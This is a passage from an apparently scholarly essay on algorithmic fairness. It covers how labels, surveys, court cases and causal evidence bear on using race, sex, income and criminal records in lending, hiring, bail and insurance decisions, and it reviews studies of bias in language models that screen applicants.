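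The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each item, 20 people who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person found any of the features. Another 20 people saw the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

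People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. With the larger difference, if 12 people in 20 would find a prohibited feature in a meal, only 8 or 9 would say that the meal breaks the rule, so a system that follows the majority could reach opposite verdicts depending on which question people answered.

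The researchers tested whether the gap arose because people who judged the rule knew more about the setting. They told another group the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or a school, and asked them about the features. The gap remained. It also remained when the researchers asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it.

Models trained on the factual labels were harsher than people. When the researchers tested them against direct judgements of new items, they wrongly found violations more often under all four rules than models trained on direct judgements did. They were also less accurate, by about as much as if the researchers had discarded 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching to direct judgements raised accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%.

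Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. They conclude that judgement cannot be neatly divided into finding facts and applying a rule. A simpler explanation is that people require stronger evidence before they accuse anyone. Developers could imitate this by keeping the factual labels and raising the threshold, for example by requiring 15 of 20 people, instead of 11, to find a feature. But the gap varied so much between the rules that each would need its own threshold, and developers would have to collect some direct judgements to set it.

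Reviewers might likewise be more willing to call an applicant's income "unstable" than to say that the bank should refuse the loan. But the experiment does not show that loan officers would be lenient. Its participants had no stake in the result, whereas a bank may blame an officer for every default and never notice when the officer refuses a good applicant. An officer in that position may refuse applicants when in doubt.

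### Language models that screen applicants

Employers and lenders can now ask a language model to assess an application. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of text. They then usually have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well on that prediction. The model's rating of a CV therefore reflects what people have written and what raters have liked. It does not draw on records of how similar applicants performed in the job unless the employer supplies them.

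Researchers test these systems much as Collier tested the St George's program, by changing the applicant's apparent race or sex and leaving everything else the same. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several models score about 361,000 CVs. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, but lower scores to Black men. The researchers estimate that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

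Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger differences in more realistic tests. Earlier work had suggested that a short instruction not to discriminate could remove the bias. The instruction stopped working when they added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

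The direction was different for loans. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications with altered details. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved as often. Telling the models to avoid bias removed most of the gap in approvals.

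A stable estimate of repayment or job performance should not change with a company's description of its culture. The results would make more sense if the models' answers depended partly on what seems acceptable in a given setting. But none of these studies separates the effect of approval training from that of the text the models learned from first. The studies also do not test whether the ratings predict anything, and developers have since replaced the models tested. An employer that wants to use a current model would need to repeat the name-changing test with its own instructions and compare the ratings with the later performance of people it hired.

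### Which attributes people think fair

Building a model that reflects what people accept requires asking them. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS. Respondents saw ten kinds of information that the tool's questionnaire covers, with an example question for each, and said whether it was fair to use that information to decide who gets bail. The table shows the answers of 196 experienced Mechanical Turk workers. A survey company chose the other 380 people to resemble the US population. They ranked the kinds of information similarly but disagreed more with one another.

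| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
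| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The researchers also asked people to rate each attribute on eight properties, using a seven-point scale, and estimated how each property affected the odds that someone would call the attribute fair. Relevance to the decision mattered most. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds by 2.47, so three extra points multiplied them by about 15. People were also more likely to accept an attribute if they thought that it was reliable, that it could cause a defendant to break bail, or that the defendant could choose to change it. They were less likely to accept it if they considered it private or thought that using it could create a vicious circle.

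Two of the properties concerned discrimination: whether membership of a protected group could cause the attribute, and whether using the attribute could harm such groups. Neither had a statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for the other properties. This result offers little evidence of public support for Hellman's principle, but it is not a direct test, because the researchers asked about the influence of group membership and never mentioned injustice. Fear of a vicious circle did affect people's answers, and it is closer to Eidelson's concern about lasting inequality.

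The survey gives more support to Jorgensen's idea that people should be able to control what counts against them. Most respondents rejected using family history, which would help Brett, the prisoner with criminal relatives. But almost all accepted using a defendant's own record, although arrests partly reflect where police patrol. A tool that used only widely accepted attributes would still carry some effects of past injustice into bail decisions. It might lose little accuracy, since Dressel and Farid's formula, which used only age and past convictions, predicted rearrest at least as well as COMPAS.

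Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that a single formula using people's ratings of the eight properties correctly predicted about 88% of the time whether they would call an attribute fair. The researchers infer that people share much the same moral reasoning and disagree mainly about facts, such as whether a bad neighbourhood causes crime. They hope that better evidence might therefore resolve disagreements.

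That conclusion depends on relevance being a factual matter. The survey question was whether information was "relevant for making this decision", and someone who thinks it wrong to hold school grades against a defendant may call them irrelevant for that reason. Evidence that grades predict rearrest might not change this person's mind. If people answer this way, the formula is predicting one moral judgement from another.

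*A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) goes further by building a definition of fairness from people's answers about which attributes a decision may morally depend on, again using the example of predicting crime. Anyone using such a method has to decide whose answers count. Of the Mechanical Turk workers in the COMPAS survey, 76% were white and 51% had a degree, and people awaiting bail hearings might have answered differently.

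### When the outcome is someone else's reaction

Sometimes the outcome to be predicted is people's acceptance. A salesperson succeeds only if customers buy, and customers may be prejudiced. In 1983 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer introduced the term *reaction qualifications* for characteristics that make someone effective at a job by causing the right reactions in the people they serve (quoted in Midtgaard, *Reaction Qualifications, Discrimination, and Paternalism*, 2024). All other qualifications, such as a pilot's ability to fly, are *technical qualifications*.

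*Merit and Reaction Qualifications* (Wisniewska, 2024) describes a shoe shop whose customers are mostly racist. The owner is not racist, but she knows that a Black salesperson will sell fewer shoes than a white one, so she hires the white applicant. A model trained on the shop's sales would recommend the same choice. Its forecast would be correct, and better data would not change it, because the customers' prejudice does reduce sales. Among real businesses in four large American metropolitan areas, the racial mix of customers has a sizable effect on whom the businesses hire, especially for jobs with direct customer contact.

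In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a US appeals court considered whether an accurate forecast of this kind could justify discrimination. Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant in 1967, and Pan Am rejected him because it hired only women for the job. US law allows an employer to select by sex if this is "reasonably necessary" to the normal operation of its business. The trial court ruled for Pan Am. It found that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, and that women were better on average at reassuring anxious passengers and giving friendly service. It also found that sex was the best initial test available, so considering men would lower the average standard.

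The appeals court reversed the decision without disputing any of these findings. Judge Tuttle wrote that the business of an airline is to carry passengers safely, and that a pleasant atmosphere is "tangential" to this. Pan Am could still consider how well each applicant dealt with passengers, but it could not exclude all men just because most might do this less well. Tuttle also observed that the law was largely meant to overcome prejudices like the passengers' preferences. These preferences could count only if the airline could not otherwise perform its main function.

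Sex might predict passengers' satisfaction, but the court in effect held that satisfaction was the wrong outcome to use for excluding a whole sex. *Levin v. Delta Air Lines Inc*, a later case about Delta's policy on pregnant flight attendants, applies the same distinction between safety and passengers' taste for attractive staff. In principle, American courts accept customers' preferences as a defence only in a few matters, such as safety, privacy and authenticity. The shoe shop could not rely on the exception that Pan Am tried to use, because that exception covers sex, religion and national origin but not race.

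Philosophers disagree about why an employer should ignore some of customers' reactions and not others. Andrew Mason, whose view Wisniewska discusses, holds that an employer has a strong moral reason to ignore a reaction in any of four cases: customers are to blame for not seeing some applicants as equals; the reaction expresses something objectionable; counting it would give too little weight to some applicants' interests; or counting it would worsen existing unfair disadvantages or contribute to rights violations.

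Wisniewska thinks this forbids too much. She imagines a record company choosing between two equally good singers and signing the better-looking one, because audiences will like her more. The standard may be unjust, but singers know that looks are part of the job and can expect a record company to consider them. Nobody applying to work in a shoe shop expects to be judged by race. In her view, a reaction counts towards merit only if applicants could have foreseen it from the usual understanding of the job and considering it does not violate widely shared norms against discrimination.

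She also distinguishes doing a job well from being useful to the employer. A salesperson who blackmailed customers might sell many shoes but would not be better qualified. A model trained on sales cannot separate the two. A shop could instead train it on how well people know the stock or fit shoes, which would leave out much of the customers' prejudice, though the owner would still lose sales because of that prejudice.

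The Pan Am case is difficult for Wisniewska's account. Many people in 1967 thought of the job as women's work, so male applicants could have foreseen their rejection. Only the norm against discrimination could rule out rejecting them. But Congress had banned sex discrimination in employment only three years earlier, through an amendment added with little relevant debate the day before the House passed the bill. If the public did not yet share the norm, her test would seem to permit Pan Am's policy. To avoid this result, she would have to rely on what people ought to accept.

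Other people's reactions can also affect outcomes that seem purely financial. Suppose a member of group B applies for a loan to open a shop in the same town. Prejudiced customers will stay away, so the shop will earn less and the owner will be more likely to default. The lender needs to know this to forecast repayment. Its position differs from Pan Am's because repayment is central to lending. But by acting on an accurate forecast, the lender still passes the effects of the customers' prejudice on to the borrower.

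### What people accept and what could be justified to them

Whether a decision is justifiable depends on the reasons for it and on whether the people affected could reasonably reject those reasons. A survey measures only whether people accept the decision. The committee at St George's accepted the selection program, and Pan Am's passengers approved of its hiring policy, but neither fact shows that anyone could have justified either practice to the applicants it excluded. A bank may have an excellent reason to refuse a loan to a popular local business that cannot repay, even if the whole town objects.

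*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* applies this idea to a bank much like the lender. The bank's model approves fewer people from an ethnic minority, and the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, all of which injustice has damaged. The paper argues that calling the model biased, for example in a law or a campaign, means demanding that the bank change it, and that people may make such a demand only if nobody could *reasonably* disagree with it. A disagreement is reasonable if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality.

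Under this standard, a demand is not justifiable if even one reasonable theory of justice permits the model. A demand can be justifiable even when a majority opposes it out of prejudice or by mistake. The paper argues that common definitions of algorithmic bias fail this standard because they assume that inequality is bad in itself, or that it is always wrong to contribute to an unjust pattern, and reasonable people reject both claims.

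A medical example shows what the standard still rules out. Suppose trained staff detect 90% of serious cases of an eye disease. A program that detects 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else increases inequality but helps both groups, so it is acceptable under some reasonable theories. If it detects only 89% in the first group, those patients get worse care than they are entitled to expect. The paper argues that this would be wrong under every reasonable theory, including libertarianism, under which it could count as a form of deception. The paper also claims that no reasonable theory permits a lender to reject a Black applicant and accept a white one with the same risk.

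Under this test, a regulator would find it hard to demand that the original lender approve more low earners from B. The lender could still choose to, because the paper does not apply the requirement to a company that changes its own model.

The test puts the burden of justification on the lender's critics. But refusing a loan also affects someone else's life, and a reliable low earner from B could object to it without any error in reasoning. Wisniewska instead puts the burden on the institution, calling a selection procedure fair if the institution can justify it to the applicants, with a good reason for any disadvantage it imposes on some of them. The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same refusal when both sides are reasonable.

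The lender can explain to the applicant that 60% of people with such an income repay and that it cannot afford a repayment rate below 80%. The applicant might accept this and still ask why the lender looked only at income, if rent records would have shown at little cost that the applicant was reliable. The lender would then have to justify not checking them. The applicant's question seems more useful than whether most people approve of using income, because the answer could change what the lender does.

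Surveys can still help if researchers choose the right respondents and give them enough information. If people reject the use of family history even after learning how well it predicts reoffending and hearing from both victims of crime and defendants, their objection is not due to ignorance. It deserves more weight than a quick answer to an online survey, although well-informed people can still be prejudiced.

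### Predicting the outcome and stating the values separately

Developers can avoid confusing the two questions by training the model only on outcomes and applying values afterwards, in the open. This is the argument for keeping the most accurate predictor and adjusting its threshold. The lender would keep its estimate of 60%, announce that it will lend to some low earners anyway, and publish the expected cost. Shareholders, applicants and regulators could then argue about the policy without first working out what the score means.

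This would have exposed the policy at St George's. The school would have had to predict a real outcome, such as passing the final examinations, and then announce that it was marking down women and ethnic minorities. Prejudice persists more easily when people don't have to explain their judgements. The committee would have been unlikely to approve such a policy in writing.

The proposal works less well when people object to what a decision is based on. Suppose a parole board's model uses the criminal records of a prisoner's relatives. The board can raise or lower its threshold, but those records will still count against him. To respect the objection, the board has to remove them before it makes the prediction. It can still train the model with and without the records and publish the difference in accuracy.

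Adjusting the threshold also cannot correct for choosing the wrong outcome to predict. Even if Pan Am had trained an accurate model to predict passengers' satisfaction, the court would still have objected that satisfaction could not justify excluding men.

Some decisions have no later outcome to predict. No event will show whether a comment was abusive, or whether an applicant had a good excuse for a gap in employment, so a model can learn these things only from people's judgements. For these cases, Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgements under conditions that limit bias, instead of copying old decisions, and asking several people about each item. They also want developers to disclose the exact question that people answered. The selectors at St George's could see applicants' names and places of birth. Developers could hide these details from reviewers, and include some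 of the people the decisions will affect among the reviewers.

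## Whether the cause of a difference can be known, and whether an innocent cause permits its use

People often judge the use of an attribute by why it predicts. Credit scores, for example, help predict who will make a car insurance claim. *Sex, Causation and Algorithms* (Hellman, 2020) discusses research by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat on how American policymakers decided whether insurers could use them. People explained the same correlation in different ways. Some thought that those who are careless with money also drive carelessly, and they approved of using the scores. Others thought that poor people have weak credit and file small claims that richer drivers don't bother with, and they objected. Hellman takes these reactions as support for her principle that it is wrong to compound an injustice, although poverty can come from bad luck as well as injustice.

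A lender who wants to act on such a distinction needs to know which explanation is true. The lender example assumed job discrimination caused the whole income gap between groups A and B. A real lender would have to establish whether injustice caused any of the gap, how much of it, and whether it lowered the particular applicant's income. The answer for the applicant depends heavily on the answer for the group. The table assumes the injustice raised no one's income in group B.

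| Share of the income gap caused by injustice | High earners in B without the injustice | Low earners in B who would have been high earners | Chance that this is true of a given low earner in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 400 of 600 | 67% |
| Half | 600 | 200 of 600 | 33% |
| A quarter | 500 | 100 of 600 | 17% |

### Evidence on where the gaps come from

Researchers can't observe American history without slavery or segregation, so they look for comparisons that isolate part of their effect. *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States* (Chetty, Hendren and colleagues, 2020), for example, compares Black and white children whose parents had the same income, using anonymised records of nearly the whole US population from 1989 to 2015. In 99% of census tracts, which are small areas used for counting the population, Black boys grew up to earn less than white boys from equally rich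 families. Chetty and colleagues found no such gap in wages and employment between Black and white women.

Low parental income therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the gap among men. A cause that affected both sexes equally, such as a general difference in ability, would also have produced a gap among women. But holding parental income equal does not show that the remaining gap is unjust. The few places with small gaps tend to have little poverty, less racial bias among white residents, and many Black fathers present. Black boys who moved to such places earlier in childhood did better, which suggests that the surroundings matter but does not show which feature matters most. Fewer than 5% of Black children grow up in these places.

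Families with equal incomes can also have very different savings. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses census data, tax records and surveys to estimate racial differences in wealth since 1860. In 1860, white Americans had nearly 60 times as much wealth per person as Black Americans, most of whom were enslaved. The ratio fell to about 10 by 1920 and is about 6 today. According to the paper's model, the gap would still exist today even if both groups had faced equal conditions for building wealth since emancipation.

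Suppose, for example, that one family starts with $60,000 and another with $1,000. Each generation, their wealth doubles through investment returns and each family adds $20,000 in savings. The richer family has 60 times as much at first, 6.4 times after one generation and 4.7 times after two. The ratio never falls below 3.8, even if nobody wrongs the poorer family again. Of the gaps discussed here, the wealth gap has the clearest link to an old injustice, because nobody doubts what caused the initial gap.

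Other research traces the effect of a single policy. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods by lending risk and marked the lowest grade in red on its maps, a practice now known as *redlining*. Comparing red areas with the rest would prove little, because the agency gave low grades to places that were already poor. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) compared differences across the agency's boundaries with differences across similar lines where it had drawn none. They found that for decades the maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents, and increased segregation. They reached broadly similar results by comparing cities just above and just below the population threshold for being mapped.

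This is good evidence that a government policy caused part of a later difference between neighbourhoods. It is weaker evidence about any individual, since white families lived in red areas too, and someone who lives in one today may have moved there recently.

### Separating present discrimination from inherited discrimination

Researchers can measure discrimination by today's employers more directly. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, and the gap varied a good deal between companies. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names must have caused the difference. But such an experiment cannot detect discrimination that has already changed what people can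 put on an application.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, developed a way to measure two kinds of discrimination. They define *direct discrimination* as unequal treatment of people whose applications are otherwise the same. *Systemic discrimination* is the further gap that arises because discrimination elsewhere changed the applications. *Total discrimination* is the sum of the two.

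Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants are equally able when they first look for work. Employers discriminate, so 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants get a first job. All 200 later apply to another employer, which calls back 50% of white applicants with experience and 30% of those without. For Black applicants, the rates are 45% and 20%. The table shows how many of each 100 get a callback, including two combinations that researchers could create only with fictitious applications.

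| | 60 of 100 have experience | 40 of 100 have experience |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 42 | 38 |
| Black names | 35 | 30 |

The real gap is 12 callbacks, 42 for white applicants and 30 for Black applicants. Changing only the names on the white applications lowers their callbacks from 42 to 35, so 7 of the 12 are direct. Changing the experience as well lowers them to 30, so the other 5 are inherited. Changing experience first gives 4 inherited and 8 direct. The results differ because experience helps Black applicants more than white ones with this employer, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. If the employer used a model that ignored names and applied the rates for white applicants to everyone, it would still call back 42 white and 38 Black applicants. The remaining gap is entirely inherited, like the lender's.

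Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment like this with car-industry firms that Kline and colleagues had found to discriminate most. Among applicants with no experience, those with white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. Previous experience raised an applicant's chances by 10 points overall. They then estimated how much experience each group would gain, using the number of local vacancies and a survey of managers about how often callbacks lead to jobs. About half of the total discrimination in the later round was inherited, and a study that compared only identical applications would have missed it.

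The inherited part was largest in places with a moderate number of vacancies. Where jobs are scarce, few applicants of either race gain experience, and where jobs are plentiful, most eventually do. The figure of one half therefore describes these firms and labour markets and should not be applied to the whole country.

In the second experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for the same CVs under men's and women's names. Real hiring managers then rated the applications. Applicants with a man's name and a man's letter received wage offers 21% higher than applicants with a woman's name and a woman's letter. When the letters were the same, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Almost all of the difference came from the letters, so a manager who ignored applicants' names would still have reproduced it.

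The split also depends on where the researchers start counting. In an earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening less often to Black patients. The first compares patients with identical files and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second compares patients who gave the nurse the same history and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because nurses record white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares Black and white patients with the same rate of cancer and finds a large gap against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family's medical history. All three measurements are correct, but they have different starting points. A researcher who starts with the file will find nothing inherited, while one who starts before any group difference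 arose will count the whole gap. Researchers cannot tell from the data which earlier differences count as unjust.

Knowing the cause may not change what people do either. In an experiment reported in the same version, the researchers told hiring managers that earlier discrimination had left Black applicants with less work experience. The managers still rated those applicants about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, and nearly all of that gap came from the difference in experience.

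### Other causes, and unequal chances to develop

The economist Thomas Sowell argues in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018) that a gap between groups is not itself evidence of discrimination. Success often requires several things at once, and people who lack any one of them may fail completely. Suppose a career requires five things, and members of one group have an 80% chance of having each, while members of another have a 70% chance. If the chances are independent, 33% of the first group and 17% of the second will have all five, so a modest difference in each requirement nearly doubles the success rate. Sowell also points out that groups differ in average age, and that even within a family, firstborn children tend to do better than their siblings on some measures.

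These examples are a good reason not to infer injustice from a gap alone. They are a weaker objection to studies that assign names at random or compare similar neighbourhoods. By the same arithmetic, slight discrimination at each of five steps could also produce a large gap. More troublingly, the arithmetic implies that there may be no single answer to how much of a gap injustice caused. Suppose an applicant needed both good schooling and a family contact to get a well-paid job, and lacked the schooling because of injustice and the contact because of bad luck. Removing the injustice alone would not have got her the job, but it would have if she had had the contact.

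The economist Glenn Loury is a different kind of critic. He thinks the American racial hierarchy is unjust, but that a focus on biased employers misses much of it. He distinguishes *reward bias*, in which people with the same skills get different rewards, from *development bias*, in which people have unequal chances to acquire skills, and he considers development bias the greater problem today. In a passage that Eidelson quotes, Loury explains that people gain skills partly through racially segregated social networks, so a person's chances depend on the "present and past skill attainments" of others in the same group.

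If Loury is right, experiments with names will detect only the smaller part of the problem. Development bias is also harder to describe as a wrong that someone did to the applicant. It can continue because people befriend and marry others like themselves, and few would say that each such choice is unjust. Unlike a lender concerned with patterned inequality, a lender that follows Hellman would have to decide whether a disadvantage that began with an injustice still counts as an injustice when it now persists through ordinary choices.

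### From a probability to a person

Hellman accepts that a lender cannot know that injustice caused a correlation. She replies that people have to act on their best evidence, and that a good reason to suspect injustice gives them a reason not to compound it, which is stronger the more likely the injustice is. She allows that public policy may require more certainty, but thinks there is strong enough evidence that injustice causes many correlations with race and sex. She also avoids the dispute over whether race or sex can be a cause, because she claims only that injustice produced the correlation.

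This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but it has an odd result for individuals. Suppose the lender would lower its 80% threshold by 24 points, to 56%, for an applicant it knew to be poor because of discrimination. Low earners score 60%, so that applicant would get a loan. If the lender knows only that a low earner from B has a two in three chance of being a victim, and adjusts in proportion, it lowers the threshold by 16 points, to 64%. It then refuses all 600 low earners in B, including the 400 victims it would have approved if it had known who they were. If the full reduction were 36 points, the proportional threshold would be 56%, and the lender would approve all 600, including 200 whom the injustice had not made poor.

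In either case, the lender judges people by their group's average history, much as a lender who knows only an applicant's group judges them by its average repayment. The lender must also know who belongs to B, since low earners in A get no reduction. Individual evidence would be better where it exists. An applicant might show that she attended an underfunded school, or that a court found her former employer guilty of wage discrimination. But most discrimination leaves no such record, and asking for proof would favour people who can document what happened to them.

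A harder test is a low earner from B who arrived in the country last year and earns little because employers do not recognise her foreign qualifications. If the lender knows only her group, she gets the same benefit under Hellman's reasoning as anyone else in B. If the lender also knows when she arrived, the chance that the country's past discrimination made her poor falls to nearly zero, leaving almost no reason to lower the threshold. The lender should then treat her less favourably than someone from B who was born in the country and has the same income and chance of repaying.

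Some people will accept this because they think the country owes more to those it wronged. It seems less attractive because employers who dislike an applicant's name do not ask when she arrived in the country. She may face job discrimination within months, so she becomes more likely to be a victim the longer she stays. Injustice in her country of origin may also have made her poor, and Hellman does not say that only local injustice counts.

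Hellman considers a similar problem in sex discrimination law, where a person may challenge a rule without having suffered from past sexism. One of her answers is that if injustice caused a correlation between sex and some trait, every woman is at risk of having suffered from it. This answer helps only when the woman's history is unknown. Another possible answer, which Hellman credits to Eidelson, is that the duty is forward-looking and part of a duty to make society fair. The immigrant could then benefit regardless of her past. But the principle would no longer be mainly about what the lender owes a victim, and would be close to Eidelson's own view.

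### When the cause is innocent

Anyone who thinks an unjust cause counts against using a group difference must also explain what follows if the cause is innocent. American courts more readily allow men and women to be treated differently when the difference between them is biological, but Hellman thinks biology matters only because it makes injustice a less likely cause. She would have courts ask whether earlier sex-based injustice plausibly explains the difference, and then whether basing decisions on sex would compound that injustice.

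*Reed v. Reed* (1971), the case about estate administrators in Idaho, suits this approach well. The Supreme Court said it was arbitrary to prefer men merely to avoid a hearing on who was better suited. Hellman uses an argument from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon to show why accuracy could not have justified the law. In an even more sexist society, fewer women would have had any financial education, so sex would have predicted financial skill better, but the law would have been no more justified.

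Her second question explains why an innocent cause is not always needed. The Virginia Military Institute could not exclude women, but it may set different physical standards for them. Even if injustice partly explains the difference in strength, separate standards open the institute to more women.

Whether a risk tool compounds injustice can depend on how it uses sex. Suppose 20% of women and 40% of men reoffend, and a particular woman has a 30% risk. A tool that includes sex in its prediction can account for women's lower average risk. A tool that ranks her only against other women will rate her as fairly dangerous, although she is safer than the average man. The state told the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that COMPAS compares people only with others of the same sex. Hellman is unsure whether injustice explains why men commit more violence. If it does, she thinks comparing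 women only with women is more likely to compound injustice, while using sex as an input may be acceptable.

Other cases fit less well. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drink-driving. No obvious injustice to either sex explains that difference. Hellman replies that some men who brought sex discrimination cases may have suffered injustice because they wanted roles thought suitable only for women, such as nursing. Alternatively, a man may be entitled to challenge a rule that compounds an injustice to women. Neither reply explains what was wrong with the beer law, unless young men drive drunk because of an unjust upbringing. The Court's explanation, that 2% is too small a share to justify restricting all young men, seems more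 natural.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court allowed what Hellman's principle condemns. Massachusetts gave veterans lifelong preference for government jobs, so women's exclusion from much of military service also kept them out of the civil service. The Court upheld the rule because the state had not adopted it to exclude women. Hellman accepts that the decision is a problem for her reading and concludes that the law should change.

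Pensions give a clearer test because the group difference favours women, who live longer on average. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees pay 14.84% more into their pension fund than men on the same salary, because women on average collect more. Injustice to women did not cause their longer lives, but in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court still held that the higher contributions were illegal. The Court accepted that women live longer on average, but pointed out that many women die sooner than the average man and that the statute protects individuals. It also noted that part of the difference might come from men smoking more, but its ruling did not depend on this.

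The European Union's highest court reached a similar result in 2011. An EU directive told insurers to stop setting premiums by sex, but let countries make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception. The court ruled it invalid from 21 December 2012, because it could have continued indefinitely and so defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General advising the court, had argued that insurers were using sex as a stand-in for habits and working conditions that also affect how long people live.

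Neither ruling contradicts Hellman's claims about the US Constitution, since *Manhart* interpreted an employment statute and *Test-Achats* applied European law. She thinks using sex in decisions can be wrong for other reasons, particularly if it demeans people. But requiring women to contribute more to a pension because they are expected to live longer is hardly demeaning. The complaint in *Manhart* is that a woman who will die at 68 has to pay for the long lives of other women. Concern about patterned inequality would also support that ruling, because women already earned less than men. That concern fits *Test-Achats* less well, since ignoring sex raises car insurance premiums for young women.

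An innocent cause does not by itself make a difference acceptable to use. People can object to being judged by their group's average whether biology, smoking or injustice produced it. But that objection alone would also rule out considering income, because lenders judge reliable low earners by the average of other low earners, and few people would ban this. The law singles out sex and race. The most plausible reason is that people have long used these traits to exclude others, so legislators decided not to trust even accurate generalisations about them. If so, history helps to explain which traits the law protects, and a court can apply the rule without tracing the cause of each correlation.

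## Whether leaving an attribute out helps the people it describes

A ban on using an attribute is simple to apply but may not help the people the attribute describes. Suppose a law stops the lender from asking about income. If the lender also cannot tell which group applicants belong to, it must give everyone the average score of 78%. With the threshold at 80%, it refuses all 2,000 applicants, including the high earners in B. With the threshold at 75%, it approves them all, including 800 low earners it would previously have refused. If the lender can guess applicants' groups, it uses statistical discrimination and refuses everyone in B at either threshold.

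The effect of a ban therefore depends on what the lender does without the information. Researchers have studied the same question in hiring, credit and medicine.

### Hiding criminal records from employers

Many American job application forms have a box to tick for applicants with a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws forbid the question, though employers can usually check records later. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, cite a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties that had adopted some version by 2021. Supporters hoped to help Black men in particular. By one estimate, 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. But employers who cannot see whether applicants have a record may assume that Black applicants do.

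Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its ban-the-box law. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Some employers had never asked about records, so the researchers used them as a comparison group to account for other changes over the same months.

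Employers who asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call applicants without a record than those with one. Before ban-the-box laws, these employers called white applicants 7% more often than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, the gap was 43%. In an earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2016) reported that the gap grew by about 4 percentage points. There was some evidence that Black applicants without records lost callbacks and white applicants with records gained them.

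The gap grew by more than it would have if employers had been relying on accurate averages. In the draft, a conviction lowered the callback rate from 13.6% to 8.4%, a difference of 5.2 points. If employers had treated each applicant according to the true conviction rate of his group, a difference of 19 points between the groups would have widened the gap by only about 1 point. To widen it by 4 points, employers would have to believe that the rates differ by about 77 points. The difference among young male applicants may not be the same as in the whole population, but it is not nearly that large. Agan and Starr also conclude that employers were relying on exaggerated impressions of the racial difference.

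Because the researchers controlled every detail of the applications, this is strong evidence about callbacks for entry-level jobs in two places, but it does not show who was eventually hired. *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) examined employment instead, comparing places that adopted the laws at different times. It used data for 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, and found that the laws reduced the chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, among young Black men without a college degree.

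Later work casts doubt on this result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, corrects errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. The corrections hardly change the estimate from the Current Population Survey, but the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, shows no significant effect on employment. The difference between the two surveys' estimates is too large to attribute to chance.

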